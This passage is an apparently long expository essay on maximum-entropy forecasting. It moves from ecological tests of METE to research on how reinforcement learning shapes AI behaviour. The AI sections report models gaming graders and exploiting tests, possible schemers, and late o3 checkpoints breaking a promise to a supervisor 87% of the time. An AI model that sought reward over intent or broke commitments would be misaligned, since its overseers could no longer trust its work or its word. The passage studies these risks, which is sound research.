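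The value of E makes almost no difference to the abundances, but including energy in the problem changes them completely. *Invariance in ecological pattern* (2019) criticises the theory because a limit on average abundance isn't enough to produce the log-series, so Harte had to add further assumptions. *The statistical mechanics of community assembly and species distribution* (2010) describes another way to get the log-series, without energy, by giving the abundances unequal starting weights. A weight of 1/n for abundance n produces the log-series exactly. Including energy therefore has the same effect on the abundances as choosing a reference distribution, and we can't credit the result to the entropy rule alone.

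A similar choice affects the predictions about space. Suppose a species has ten trees in a plot, and we want the chance that all ten are in the same half. If we give equal weight to every way of assigning individual trees to halves, the chance is 0.2%. If we give equal weight to each of the eleven splits from 0–10 to 10–0, it is 18%. In *Entropy maximization and the spatial distribution of species*, Haegeman and Etienne argue that ecologists, like physicists, get very different answers from the method depending on how they define the elementary configurations. We can find out which definition suits real species only by testing the predictions against data.

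### Two successes and two failures in 60 forests

The data support the log-series well. In 2012 Ethan White, Katherine Thibault and Xiao Xiao tested it on 15,848 communities of birds, mammals, plants and butterflies. From only the number of species and the total number of individuals in each community, they could account for 83% to 93% of the variation in the number of individuals at each rank, from the most common species to the rarest.

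However, many theories predict few common species and many rare ones. Xiao, McGlinn and White (2013), in *A strong test of the Maximum Entropy Theory of Ecology*, count more than twenty models of species abundance alone. To test METE more severely, they checked four of its predictions on a single dataset of 379,022 trees of 1,943 species, from 60 forest plots around the world. They measured fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of the observations, and negative for worse ones.

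| Prediction | R² for all plots together | Results for single plots |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees in each species | 0.96 | Above 0.8 in 59 of 60 |
| Sizes of all the trees | 0.89 | Above 0.8 in 49 of 60 |
| Sizes of trees within a species | 0.15 | Below 0 in 49 of 60 |
| Average size in rare and common species | −2.24 | Below 0 in all 60 |

The first two results are impressive for a theory with no adjustable settings, though they make it look slightly more accurate than it is. Xiao and colleagues sorted both the predicted and the observed values from largest to smallest, and two sorted lists tend to resemble each other. But sorting doesn't guarantee a good score, since they also sorted the sizes within each species, and those predictions failed.

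Both failures have the same cause. In the formula for R, the more individuals a species has, the less energy each is likely to use. Common species should therefore have smaller trees, and every species should use roughly the same total energy. In real forests, a species' abundance is only weakly related to the size of its trees.

Trees were also a favourable choice for testing METE, which implies that the smallest individuals of every species are the most numerous. This is often true of trees, which keep growing, but most animals stop growing at an adult size, so their sizes cluster around a middle value. Xiao and colleagues excluded animals because they expected two of the four predictions to fail automatically for animals. They also didn't measure energy use directly but estimated it from the square of each trunk's diameter, although other formulas gave similar results.

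Across 76 forest communities, a process model of birth, growth and death that treats all species as equivalent fits the combined data on abundance and size better than METE does. Both theories predict abundance well, so we can't use abundance alone to judge which is closer to the truth. The details of how trees grow and die matter more when a forecaster predicts several features at once.

### Forests that are still changing

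The state variables describe a community at one moment, and the theory works best when they stay roughly constant. In 2020, Erica Newman and colleagues compared two stands of Bishop pine, a tree that depends on fire to reproduce. One stand had gone at least 40 years without a major disturbance. Fire had killed the other stand 17 years before the survey, and new trees had grown in its place. METE's predictions fitted the older stand better. Two stands are a small sample, but the difference is in the direction that the counting account of maximum entropy would predict. A gas that has just entered a larger container also needs time to spread out before the usual formulas apply.

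In 2021 Harte, Kaito Umemura and Micah Brush extended the theory to changing communities, under the name DynaMETE. They added equations for processes such as birth, death, growth and migration, and used the state variables' rates of change as additional constraints. They model a disturbance as a change in one of these processes, such as a higher death rate. The theory then predicts how the totals and distributions change over time, and different disturbances produce different patterns. DynaMETE reduces to METE when nothing is changing.

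DynaMETE is a sensible repair, but it loses much of METE's appeal. METE needs only four totals and no knowledge of how organisms live. To use DynaMETE, an ecologist has to know or assume how births, deaths and growth work in the community, and which of them the disturbance has altered.

### Shipley's traits and his critics

METE doesn't predict which species will be common. In 2006 Bill Shipley, Denis Vile and Éric Garnier tried to predict this for plants at 12 sites spanning 42 years of recovery after farming stopped. They measured eight traits of 30 species and averaged each trait over the plants at a site, counting abundant species more heavily. For each site, they then chose the most even distribution of species that matched all eight averages, which gives higher forecasts to species with the traits that do well there. The forecasts accounted for 94% of the variation in abundance.

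Critics soon objected that the argument was circular, because Shipley and colleagues had calculated the trait averages from the abundances they then predicted. In an extreme case, if a site has three species and we know the averages of two traits, we have three equations for the three abundances, because the abundances must also add up to 100%. We can almost always solve these equations exactly, even if one trait is as irrelevant as the number of letters in each species' name. With 30 species, eight averages don't fully determine the abundances, but they can still narrow the possibilities a great deal. Christian Marks and Helene Muller-Landau concluded in 2007 that the entropy rule was relatively unimportant and that the high accuracy was largely a statistical effect.

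Shipley replied in 2010 with a test of whether the traits matter. An ecologist shuffles the traits among the species at random, recalculates the averages from the real abundances, makes a new forecast, and repeats this many times. If the real traits give a better fit than nearly all the shuffled ones, they contain information about abundance, and the arithmetic alone can't explain the fit. Later work on other plant communities also found that the method did better than null models and comparable regressions.

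These replies support the claim that traits are related to abundance, but they don't show that the 94% measures how well the method predicts. To measure that, an ecologist would have to estimate the trait averages from something other than the plants being predicted, such as the soil or the time since farming stopped. Similarly, if a company takes an AI agent's success rate from the same logs it later uses to check the forecast, some of the agreement between the forecast and the logs is guaranteed.

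### Why competing organisms can still be predictable

A method based on counting arrangements can predict something about the trees in a forest. This may seem odd, because the trees compete for light and evolution favours those that compete well.

Part of the explanation is that METE makes an easy prediction. It predicts a list of abundances without species names, so the forecast is equally good whether competition makes oak or birch the most common tree. The theory also takes the totals as given. If a species evolves to use light more efficiently, the effect may appear in the number of individuals or their total energy use, which the ecologist measures after the competition has taken place. Sunlight and space also limit the whole forest, and no tree can do much to change either.

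Within those limits, a great many histories lead to the same pattern. One species may be rare because of a fungus and another because its seeds don't travel far. With a hundred species and thousands of trees, these accidents largely cancel out. As Xiao and colleagues note, ecologists have long known that different processes can produce the same pattern. This makes the pattern easy to predict but hard to use as evidence of its causes.

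The same account can explain the failures. Trees of one species inherit a similar way of growing, so whatever makes one of them large tends to make the others large too. Averaging over the trees of that species doesn't cancel out this shared cause, however many trees there are. Disturbance causes a different problem, because a fire affects the whole stand at once and changes the totals on which the forecast depends.

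An AI system deployed on thousands of tasks is more like a single species than a forest, because the same weights handle every task. Some errors will cancel out across different tasks, but a habit of the model's will recur wherever the situation brings it out, just as the shape of Wolf's die affected all 20,000 throws. Adding more tasks will not average out such a habit, though repeated tests can reveal it as long as the conditions stay the same.

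## How closely trained models follow the baseline

An immense number of weight settings would fit a model's training data equally well, and training produces one of them. The maximum-entropy forecast is a sound baseline, or default until evidence points elsewhere, if that setting is usually a typical one. Researchers have tested this by comparing trained networks with networks whose weights they drew at random. They have also measured how far fine-tuning and reinforcement learning move a model from where it started, which matters more for the systems people use today.

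### Drawing networks at random

A forecast based on counting weight settings treats training as if it drew weights at random and kept the draws that fit the data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, instead repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If it still produces each behaviour about as often as the kept draws do, trained networks are typical of the networks that fit the data.

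Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021). In one experiment, they trained many networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to sort 10,000 handwritten digits into two classes, and recorded the labels each network gave to 100 new images. They compared how often training produced each set of labels with how often random draws would. They estimated the second frequency with a formula for infinitely wide networks, because random draws almost never fit 10,000 images. The two probabilities rose and fell together over many orders of magnitude. The choice of training algorithm and the number of images per update had smaller effects.

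In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) sampled networks directly instead of using the estimate. They drew random weights for small image networks until one classified every training image correctly. This limited them to two-class tasks with a few dozen images at most. If 32 labels were independent coin tosses, a random network would get them all right about once in 4 billion draws. Fewer draws are needed in practice because a network's labels aren't independent, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of images. The randomly drawn networks did about as well on new images as networks that gradient descent had trained to the same loss.

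*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found a limit to the agreement between gradient descent and random draws. With few training images, widening a network improved the results of gradient descent but not those of random draws, so part of the benefit must come from gradient descent itself. Extra depth hurt both kinds of network about equally.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes a way to estimate the volume of the region around a network's trained weights in which its outputs stay nearly the same. The algorithm moves away from the weights in random directions until the outputs change by a set amount, then calculates the volume from the distances. The volume shrank as a small language model trained, which fits the idea that it was learning more complex behaviour. Networks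 that fitted their training data but failed on new data, like the ones Goldstein and colleagues made on purpose, occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well. In many cases the basic method gives only a lower bound on the volume. It also measures the region around only one solution, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how much volume the same behaviour occupies elsewhere.

Good solutions also seem to be common near a pretrained model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many networks with weights close to those of a pretrained network do better than it at some particular task. It describes a training method that makes random changes to the weights, keeps the best versions and combines their predictions. However, these versions specialise in different tasks, so models near the pretrained one can still behave differently from each other.

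In reinforcement learning, volume and reward can favour different policies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret, meaning a large shortfall from the best possible reward, to complex policies with low regret. Agents in a small grid world did this in sudden steps. A simple policy takes up more room in the space of weights, so it can persist for a while even though a better one exists. A forecast made between steps may look excellent until the next step occurs.

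These experiments are good evidence that volume helps explain why networks generalise at all. They provide much less evidence about which of two behaviours a large model will have when both fit its training equally well, and questions about AI behaviour are usually of that kind.

### Staying close to the starting model

When developers fine-tune a pretrained model, they add the constraint that it succeed at the new task. The baseline is then the successful policy with the lowest relative entropy to the pretrained model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning tends to find this policy.

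Researchers trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up and placing objects. For each task they compared fine-tuning on worked examples with reinforcement learning that had no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. The two methods reached similar scores on the new task, but the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability on unrelated tests. Relative entropy between the old and new policies, measured on the new task, accounted for about 71% of the variation in how much the language models forgot, and for 96% in a small image-labelling experiment.

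The image experiment also tested the effect of closeness separately from that of the training method. The network had to label even digits with any even number and odd digits with any odd number, so many policies were fully correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct policy closest to the original network and fine-tuned the network on labels drawn from that policy. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

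One explanation treats each round of reinforcement learning as two steps. First, the model makes attempts and training discards the failures. Then training adjusts the weights to imitate the successes. Discarding failures doesn't change the proportions among the successes, so the process ends at the successful policy closest to the original model. By contrast, training on worked examples written by someone else can pull the model towards a solution it would never have produced.

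Relative entropy can be low even when the frequency of a rare behaviour changes a lot. If a behaviour goes from 1 task in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and the other behaviours keep their relative proportions, the relative entropy is only 0.036 nats, less than half the distance between the old programming agent and the forecast for the new one.

### Why the common route gets commoner

The programming agent's forecast kept proper work and work-arounds at 60 to 1 because both earned the same reward. A toy model by the research group Geodesic suggests that ordinary training doesn't keep such ratios. The model gives each action one adjustable number, and the action's probability rises with that number. Each update changes the number in proportion to

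P(action) × (its reward − the average reward)

An action that the model tries more often therefore gets more reinforcement. For two actions a and b that earn the same reward, the logarithm of P(a)/P(b) changes in proportion to

[P(a) − P(b)] × (their reward − the average reward)

As long as their reward is above average, the more common action increases its lead. If the programming agent learned in exactly this way until it succeeded on 80% of tasks, the ratio would rise from 60:1 to about 107:1. The agent would use work-arounds on 0.7% of tasks, so the forecast of 1.3% overestimates them, which is the safer error for that company. If work-arounds had been the more common route at the start, training would have amplified them instead.

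This disagrees with *RL's Razor* because the two models assume different updates. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the weights come to match the surviving attempts at each round, whereas Geodesic's model takes small steps along the gradient. Large networks share weights among all their behaviours and follow neither model exactly. Geodesic says its simulations don't prove anything about language models.

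Chance also affects which action a trained model favours. In some of Geodesic's simulations, two equally rewarded actions start with equal probability. Each update relies on a limited sample of attempts, so one action becomes more likely by luck and then keeps gaining probability, especially if the samples are small and the updates large. A forecast of 50% for each action could therefore be accurate over many training runs but badly wrong about any one of the resulting models.

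Zhong (2026) found something similar in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Zhong trained the same small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let the model choose its own reward for each answer, from 0 to 9. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the 60 trained models had quite different personas, including one that professed love for the universe and one loyal to the Party. Zhong calls this a toy project. A model that chooses its own rewards has hardly any fixed constraints to satisfy, so the personas probably varied more than they would in commercial training, where the rewards come from outside the model.

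Even with an outside reward, models can reach the same score in different ways. *PRIOR* (2026) describes three versions of a model, one trained on examples with few tool calls, one on examples with a moderate number and one on examples with many. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning.

| Examples before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards | How often the model used a tool | Calls when it did |
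|---|---|---|---|
| Few tool calls | 67.7% | 75% | 1.3 |
| A moderate number | 67.7% | 21% | 3.0 |
| Many tool calls | 66.2% | 5% | 6.3 |

A forecaster who knew only the final accuracy could not have told these models apart. Knowing the starting point would have helped with the last column, where the order stayed the same, but it would have misled anyone who expected the model with the most tool calls in its examples to keep using tools most. *PRIOR* attributes this to how well tool use correlated with success, because habits that didn't help the model succeed were less likely to persist.

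According to the mathematical analysis in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), training can make even a correct strategy less likely because it is harder or more specialised than the alternatives. A forecaster who starts from the pretrained model should therefore expect training to reduce variety more than the reward alone requires.

Someone with access to the early part of a training run may forecast better by extrapolating from it. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in eight language models, one direction of change in the weights accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Change along that direction is nearly linear, so early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) are enough to predict it. The finding concerns reasoning scores, and habits that don't affect the reward may not change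 as smoothly.

### Traits that the reward never mentions

Reinforcement learning can change a behaviour that earns nothing itself if it tends to occur alongside something that does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price devised in 1970 for natural selection. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. If the trait depends only on the output itself, then

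change in the average of s = covariance of ω and s

For the programming agent, the forecast for the new version roughly halved the probability of each kind of failure. The probability of asking a person for help fell from 9% to 4.6%, a change exactly equal to its covariance of −0.044. The company's reward did not penalise asking for help, but asking never led to a passed test.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model ended up ignoring them. When they were right 50% of the time, one run of three ended with the model following almost every wrong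 suggestion in a later test. At both 75% and 90%, two runs of three did.

The same model could learn the arithmetic, since it reached 99% when it trained without suggestions. The runs that ended up copying a suggestion that was right half the time therefore received only about half the available reward. A forecaster would have been wrong about these runs whether they expected training to find the policy with the highest reward or expected the model's starting behaviour to persist. For a single run, the sensible forecast has two peaks, one near no copying and one near constant copying.

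The equation tracked the average change in copying to within 0.016, on a scale where 1 means that changing the suggestion always changes the answer. For 15 internal features of another model, predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. But Soubki and colleagues point out that the equation can't forecast a training run, because nobody can calculate ω until the next checkpoint exists.

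Real forecasts of this kind are still weak. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest in which entrants predicted how fine-tuning a model to show more or less of one tendency would change others, across 24 tendencies. Scores measured how well the predicted order of the effects matched the real one. The best scores were around 0.3, well above chance but far below 0.85, the maximum possible given the noise in the data. One of the leading entries was a theory taken from human psychology.

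### A starting distribution and a selection pressure

The behavioural selection model combines these influences by treating a model's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that affect its behaviour. A pattern might be as narrow as closing every bracket in a program or as broad as working out what will earn a high reward. How much influence a pattern ends up with depends on its implicit prior and on selection. The implicit prior covers everything that makes the pattern likely before selection, such as how often pretraining produces it and how simply a network can represent it. Reinforcement learning then selects among patterns by strengthening those that lead to rewarded actions.

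This resembles a Bayesian update, and the tilted-policy formula can illustrate it if we replace actions with patterns. Suppose a model starts with 95% of its influence in a pattern that does what the developers intended and 5% in reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader (whatever scores the model's work) rewards. The intended pattern gets an average reward of 0.9 and reward-seeking gets 1, because the grader sometimes makes mistakes that only reward-seeking exploits. Reward-seeking ends up with about 12% of the influence at β = 10 and 89% at β = 50.

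Selection favours reward-seeking in both cases, but reward-seeking would be a poor forecast in the first. Under the model, a forecast should therefore use the whole posterior, which combines the prior with selection, rather than just the pattern that reward favours most. Developers stop training before all the available reward has been gained, and training can't reinforce a pattern that never appears in it. If the pretrained model would try a certain trick once in a million attempts and training makes 100,000 attempts, there is only about a 10% chance that the trick will occur and earn any reward.

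More training shifts the balance towards selection. In another of Geodesic's simulations, an honest approach solves 80% of tasks and an exploit always earns full reward. If the exploit is rare at first, the simulated policy learns the honest approach and may follow it for a long time. In the version that follows the exact gradient, the policy still switches to the exploit if training continues long enough.

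A reward-seeker, a schemer in Carlsmith's sense and a patchwork of narrow habits that together cover every training task could all earn the maximum reward. Selection can't separate them, so which one training produces depends on the prior, the part we know least about. Arguments from simplicity favour the broad patterns, while arguments from speed favour habits that need no reasoning about reward. The counting argument for schemers is a claim about this prior, so it is open to the same disputes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the list of candidates by treating reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that selection would favour about equally.

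Patterns that look the same in training can behave very differently elsewhere. Geodesic simulated three runs with different starting mixes of an aligned and a misaligned pattern, both of which did equally well on the training task. The runs had indistinguishable training scores, but on a new task, only the run that started with mostly aligned patterns did well.

### Why more varied training may favour reward-seeking

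*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of when an AI will learn to reason about reward instead of learning each task directly. It divides attempts into those that involve such reasoning and those that don't. Each training environment has a starting rate of reward-seeking and a separate skill level for each kind of attempt. Both skills improve with practice and can in principle become perfect.

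In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over ordinary task skill if it is more effective from the start and the ordinary skill doesn't catch up quickly, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves faster. Otherwise the model learns the task directly, and once that skill is nearly perfect, reward-seeking can add little.

Training in more environments can favour reward-seeking over ordinary skills. Knowing how to fix one kind of program may not help with another, but a habit of asking what the grader checks could help with both, so practice in one environment strengthens it in the next. In simulations where reward-seeking has an average advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as the ordinary skills, more variety makes it more likely to dominate. If reward-seeking is rarer at the start, it needs more environments to dominate, and each tenfold drop in its starting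 probability multiplies the number needed by about the same factor.

The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions about transfer. For example, the model treats the two skills as separate, which the post itself calls unrealistic. Learning to program surely helps an agent that is also thinking about the grader. One reader objected that arithmetic also transfers widely but has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training might simply favour general competence. Another wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn.

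In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that people can use experiments to settle questions they now mostly argue about. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training set-ups.

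The toy model's prediction about variety complicates forecasting. Varied training is a standard way to stop a model from relying on a quirk of one environment, and it worked for the agent that ran right instead of looking for the coin. But it could also make a different shortcut more likely, one that works wherever there is a grader.

### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model then behave the same way. Asking the model to choose between reward and what the developers want doesn't work well either, since it may recognise the test and give the answer it expects to score best. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by changing what the model believes.

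Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. A second copy gets the same documents with the preferences reversed. If the model cares mainly about the grader, each copy will write code in the style its own documents attribute to the grader. Reversing both preferences is important because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it.

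To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement correctly identified the party each model had been trained to please. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its tests also followed the grader far more than the original, with a gap between copies of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that a second model with a weaker habit of exploiting tests moved much less.

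The main experiment used checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Preferences between other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the models hadn't just become more obedient in general.

The clearest result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without that tool.

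| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early checkpoint, and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. Both sets of documents contained a lot about honesty, and both made broken promises less common than before for the early checkpoint, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

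Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the trend was stronger on some coding tests than on others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied their method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One null result on a different model doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it counts against assuming that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

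For the late checkpoint, a measured rate of broken promises is a poor constraint unless the forecaster also knows what the model believes its grader wants. A forecaster who measured 9% and used it as a general average would be wrong by a factor of almost ten if the model later came to believe that the grader counts only finished tasks.

### Where to rely on the baseline

The baseline should be most accurate for behaviour that the starting model shows often, across a wide mix of familiar tasks, after fairly light training on the model's own attempts. Under those conditions, *RL's Razor* gives good reason to expect a trained model to stay near its starting point except where the task requires a change. A company could reasonably use the baseline to forecast the usual length and format of a support agent's replies, or which common approach a programming agent will take to a routine bug. Where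 two approaches earn the same reward, the forecaster should give somewhat more weight to the one that was already more common.

I would give the baseline much less weight for rare behaviour, even in a lightly trained model, because a small relative entropy can still allow a large proportional change in how often that behaviour occurs.

Long training weakens the match to the baseline further, as does any gap between what the grader rewards and what the developers want. If two patterns of behaviour differ in reward by 0.1, the odds shift towards the higher-scoring one by a factor of 2.7 at β = 10 and 148 at β = 50. Small samples and large updates make single runs harder to predict, and fine-tuning on other people's examples can teach a model behaviour it would never reach through its own attempts.

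Several of these problems shrink if the forecaster uses the most recent checkpoint as the reference distribution instead of the original pretrained model. The forecast then has less training left to cover, and the checkpoint already reflects the random variation in that particular run so far. Even a recent checkpoint can miss large differences in behaviour, however. In the o3 results, two copies of the late checkpoint that differed only in what they had read about the grader broke their promises at rates of 87% and 9%.

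## Why search for a high score defeats the forecast

In a maximum-entropy forecast, a kind of behaviour is probable if it is common among the behaviours that satisfy the constraints. A system that searches chooses by score instead, so it can choose a rare behaviour with a high score almost every time. The forecast can therefore fail even when the system satisfies every constraint.

### Picking the best of many plans

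Suppose an agent drafts plans for a programming task, and 1 in 1,000 of the plans that satisfy its constraints is a work-around that outscores every ordinary plan. If the agent carries out the first plan it drafts, it uses a work-around 0.1% of the time, as forecast. If it drafts n plans and carries out the one with the highest score, it uses a work-around whenever the drafts include one, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

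Researchers call this best-of-n sampling and often use it to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The table below also gives the chosen plan's real quality. An ordinary plan's score equals its quality, which follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A work-around has a quality of 0, the same as an average plan.

| Plans compared | Chance of a work-around | Average quality without work-arounds | Average quality with them |
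|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 3.85 | 0.00 |

Comparing 100 plans helps a lot, but comparing 10,000 is no better than picking one at random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines inference-time reward hacking by this pattern, in which the true reward falls beyond some threshold while the proxy reward and the relative entropy to the original model keep rising.

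Exponential tilting can misrepresent the search because it depends on how much better a work-around scores, while best-of-n depends only on which plan ranks first. If a work-around scores only slightly higher than the other plans, moderate tilting barely raises its probability, but best-of-10,000 still picks it nearly every time. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution in the limit under certain simplifying assumptions, but doesn't necessarily match it for a limited number of drafts.

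Random drafting is also a weak form of search. If only one plan in a billion were a work-around, 10,000 drafts would include one about 0.001% of the time. A system that improves a plan step by step can find much rarer ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used such a method to look for text that a reward model (a network trained to predict people's ratings) would score highly. The best text it found had a probability of about e^(−1,340) under the reference language model, which is far too low for sampling to have found it.

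### Variables that nobody constrained

A plan has many features that the constraints don't cover, and a maximum-entropy forecast leaves each at its reference distribution. But a system optimising a function of only some variables will often set the others to extreme values, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in 2014. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those other variables.

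Searching for a high score also shifts the variables connected to that score. For example, suppose a programming agent has an hour for each task and a score that counts only passed tests. Let x be the share of its spare time that it spends on passing more tests, with the rest going to security checks. If every value of x from 0 to 1 has the same starting weight, the forecast for its average is 0.5. More time on tests raises the score, so the search favours a high x. Multiplying the weights by e^(βx), where a larger β represents a stronger search, moves the average to 0.58 when β is 1, to 0.90 when β is 10, and to 0.99 when β is 100.

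β combines how strongly the system searches with how much x affects the score. A strong search can therefore shift x a lot even when x has little effect on the score. If x can change the score by only 0.01, a search of strength 1,000 still moves the average of x to 0.90.

With many such variables, the search can end up in a region to which the forecast assigns almost no probability. For 20 independent variables, the region where all of them exceed 0.9 is 1 part in 10²⁰ of the possibilities. If each has a β of 100, the system will be in that region 99.9% of the time. A gas is easy to predict because the variations of its many independent parts cancel out, but here the score pushes every part in the same direction.

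Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that if a proxy score leaves out features that matter to people, strong optimisation will give up arbitrarily large amounts of those features for arbitrarily small gains in the score. Russell's "often" matters because not every variable moves to an extreme. A variable with no direct or indirect effect on the score keeps its reference distribution under tilting, and one whose best value for the score is in the middle of its range moves towards that value.

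### Errors at the top of the scale

Even a score that covers everything people care about will contain errors, and selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. Researchers usually study this by writing the score as the true goal plus an error. If the two are independent and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, half of any high score is error on average. The best-scoring of 100 plans then has a score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, while the best-scoring of 10,000 has a score of about 5.4 and a true value of about 2.7. Searching more plans therefore widens the gap between score and true value, but the chosen plan still gets better on average.

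Results like this depend on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak effect, in which further selection by the score is useless, from a strong effect, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this distinction to four cases.

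| Goodhart effect | What happens as selection gets stronger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The goal approaches its maximum and stays correlated with the score | The goal has a much thicker upper tail than the error |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, but the correlation falls to zero | Goal and error both follow bell curves |
| Weak | The goal stays short of its maximum | The goal lies between 0 and 1, and the error has an exponential distribution |
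| Strong | The goal falls towards its minimum | Errors have a thick tail and tend to be largest when the goal is low |

The two papers define a strong effect slightly differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong whenever the goal and the score become negatively correlated among the top scorers. In one of their examples, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so very large errors are rare but not extremely rare. As selection becomes stronger, the average goal first rises, then falls back to what it would have been with no selection. This happens because only an enormous error can produce an enormous score, so the score no longer carries information about the goal.

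A high correlation between score and goal in ordinary data doesn't rule this out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are thick-tailed, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that threshold is the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until the selected share falls to about 2 in 100 billion.

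A forecaster who compares scores with real quality on 1,000 typical tasks may therefore find the same correlation in both cases. The cases differ in the size of their rarest errors, which may not occur in the sample.

### Why a relative-entropy penalty may not help

Developers use the relative-entropy penalty to keep a model where they expect the reward to be reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In this failure, which they call catastrophic Goodhart, a policy can have an average score as high as we like and a relative entropy as close to zero as we like, yet be no more useful than the original model.

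Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A new policy raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 in 100, and otherwise behaves like the old one. This adds at least 10 points to the average score, and the new policy's relative entropy to the old one is 0.15 nats. Another policy raises the probability of errors above a million from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000. It also adds at least 10 points, but its relative entropy is only 0.0003 nats. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 points would require a relative entropy of at least 50 nats.

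Forecasting has the same weakness. A system can be extremely close to a maximum-entropy forecast in relative entropy and still have a very different average for any heavy-tailed quantity, such as financial loss.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose penalising Rényi divergence instead. Relative entropy averages the logarithms of the ratios between new and old probabilities, whereas Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few huge ratios count for much more. For the two policies above it is 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the more extreme policy now has the larger penalty. They prove that a cap on this divergence limits how far the average score can rise, for a broad class of tails that excludes power laws. The guarantee covers only the score and doesn't show that real quality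 improves.

It isn't clear how often heavy tails occur in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They estimated that a model producing the best text from their search 1% of the time would have a relative entropy of 13 nats, and that its average score would rise by only two or three hundredths of a point. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and had to create heavy tails for some of their experiments. Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may have heavy tails, since many real-world quantities do, such as stock returns.

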